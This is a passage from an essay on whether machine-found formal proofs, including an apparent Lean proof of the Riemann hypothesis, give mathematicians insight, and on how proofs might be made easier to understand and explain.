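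A formal proof that nobody has read still gives people knowledge, in the ordinary sense of a true belief that they have excellent reason to hold. They can also use the result. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its answers are guaranteed only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. If a machine proved the hypothesis, people could rely on those answers without understanding the proof.

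De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they say that such a proof provides no insight. Doctors have known since the 1840s that ether makes patients unconscious, and researchers are still working out how. Mathematicians are now in a similar position. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." As Idrissi says, knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable, but the work isn't done until somebody understands what makes it true.

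In *AI is turning math into a science*, Cutts (2026) compares mathematicians of the past to an astronomer who is also the telescope, because they found results and understood them in the same act. If AI now finds the results, mathematicians can still work out what they mean, as astronomers do with observations.

### What makes a proof easier to understand

Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on how people understand computer programs, thinks that the same ideas apply to proofs. A program he wrote looked for familiar patterns in other programs and replaced each one with its name, which made the result shorter and, he hoped, clearer. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), he suggests measuring how hard a proof is by its length, not counting what the reader already knows. By this measure, "7 is prime" is longer for someone who doesn't know what a prime number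 is, because the definition has to be included.

On this view, an incomprehensible proof may have an equivalent that is much easier to follow, which people can find by spotting repeated patterns and naming them. Sernau's rewrite of the Riemann proof fits this view fairly well. Deleting unused code barely helped, but reorganizing the rest made the proof hundreds of times shorter.

The same rewrite also shows that length alone doesn't determine how easy a proof is to understand. The edition for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one, partly because people need some repetition and steps small enough to follow. Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, argues in *If math is more than proof* for what he calls a "motivated explanation". This seems to mean an explanation in which readers can see why anyone would think of each step, and such explanations are rarely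 the shortest.

Sanderson wants universities to give new explanations the kind of credit they have given to new proofs. This would be a big change. Bessis quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds". According to McBurnett, Tao similarly proposes that mathematicians put less weight on being first to prove something and more on finding its "right proof".

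People may not have to write all the explanations themselves. AI has already improved the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture and helped to produce Rubinstein's guide, but it doesn't explain proofs well yet. Idrissi complains that models write several paragraphs on elementary details and leave the key point hidden in a turn of phrase. Aaronson, as Torres reports, expects that distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof will take years, but he wrote that five days before Sernau's rewrite.

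A fluent explanation can also make readers feel they understand a proof when they don't. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to solve new puzzles afterwards, and mathematicians could test themselves in a similar way. The Lean proof doesn't cover many conjectures related to the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge expects the method to extend to some of them. If number theorists who had studied an explanation could extend the method without a machine, they would have learned the concept as well as the result.
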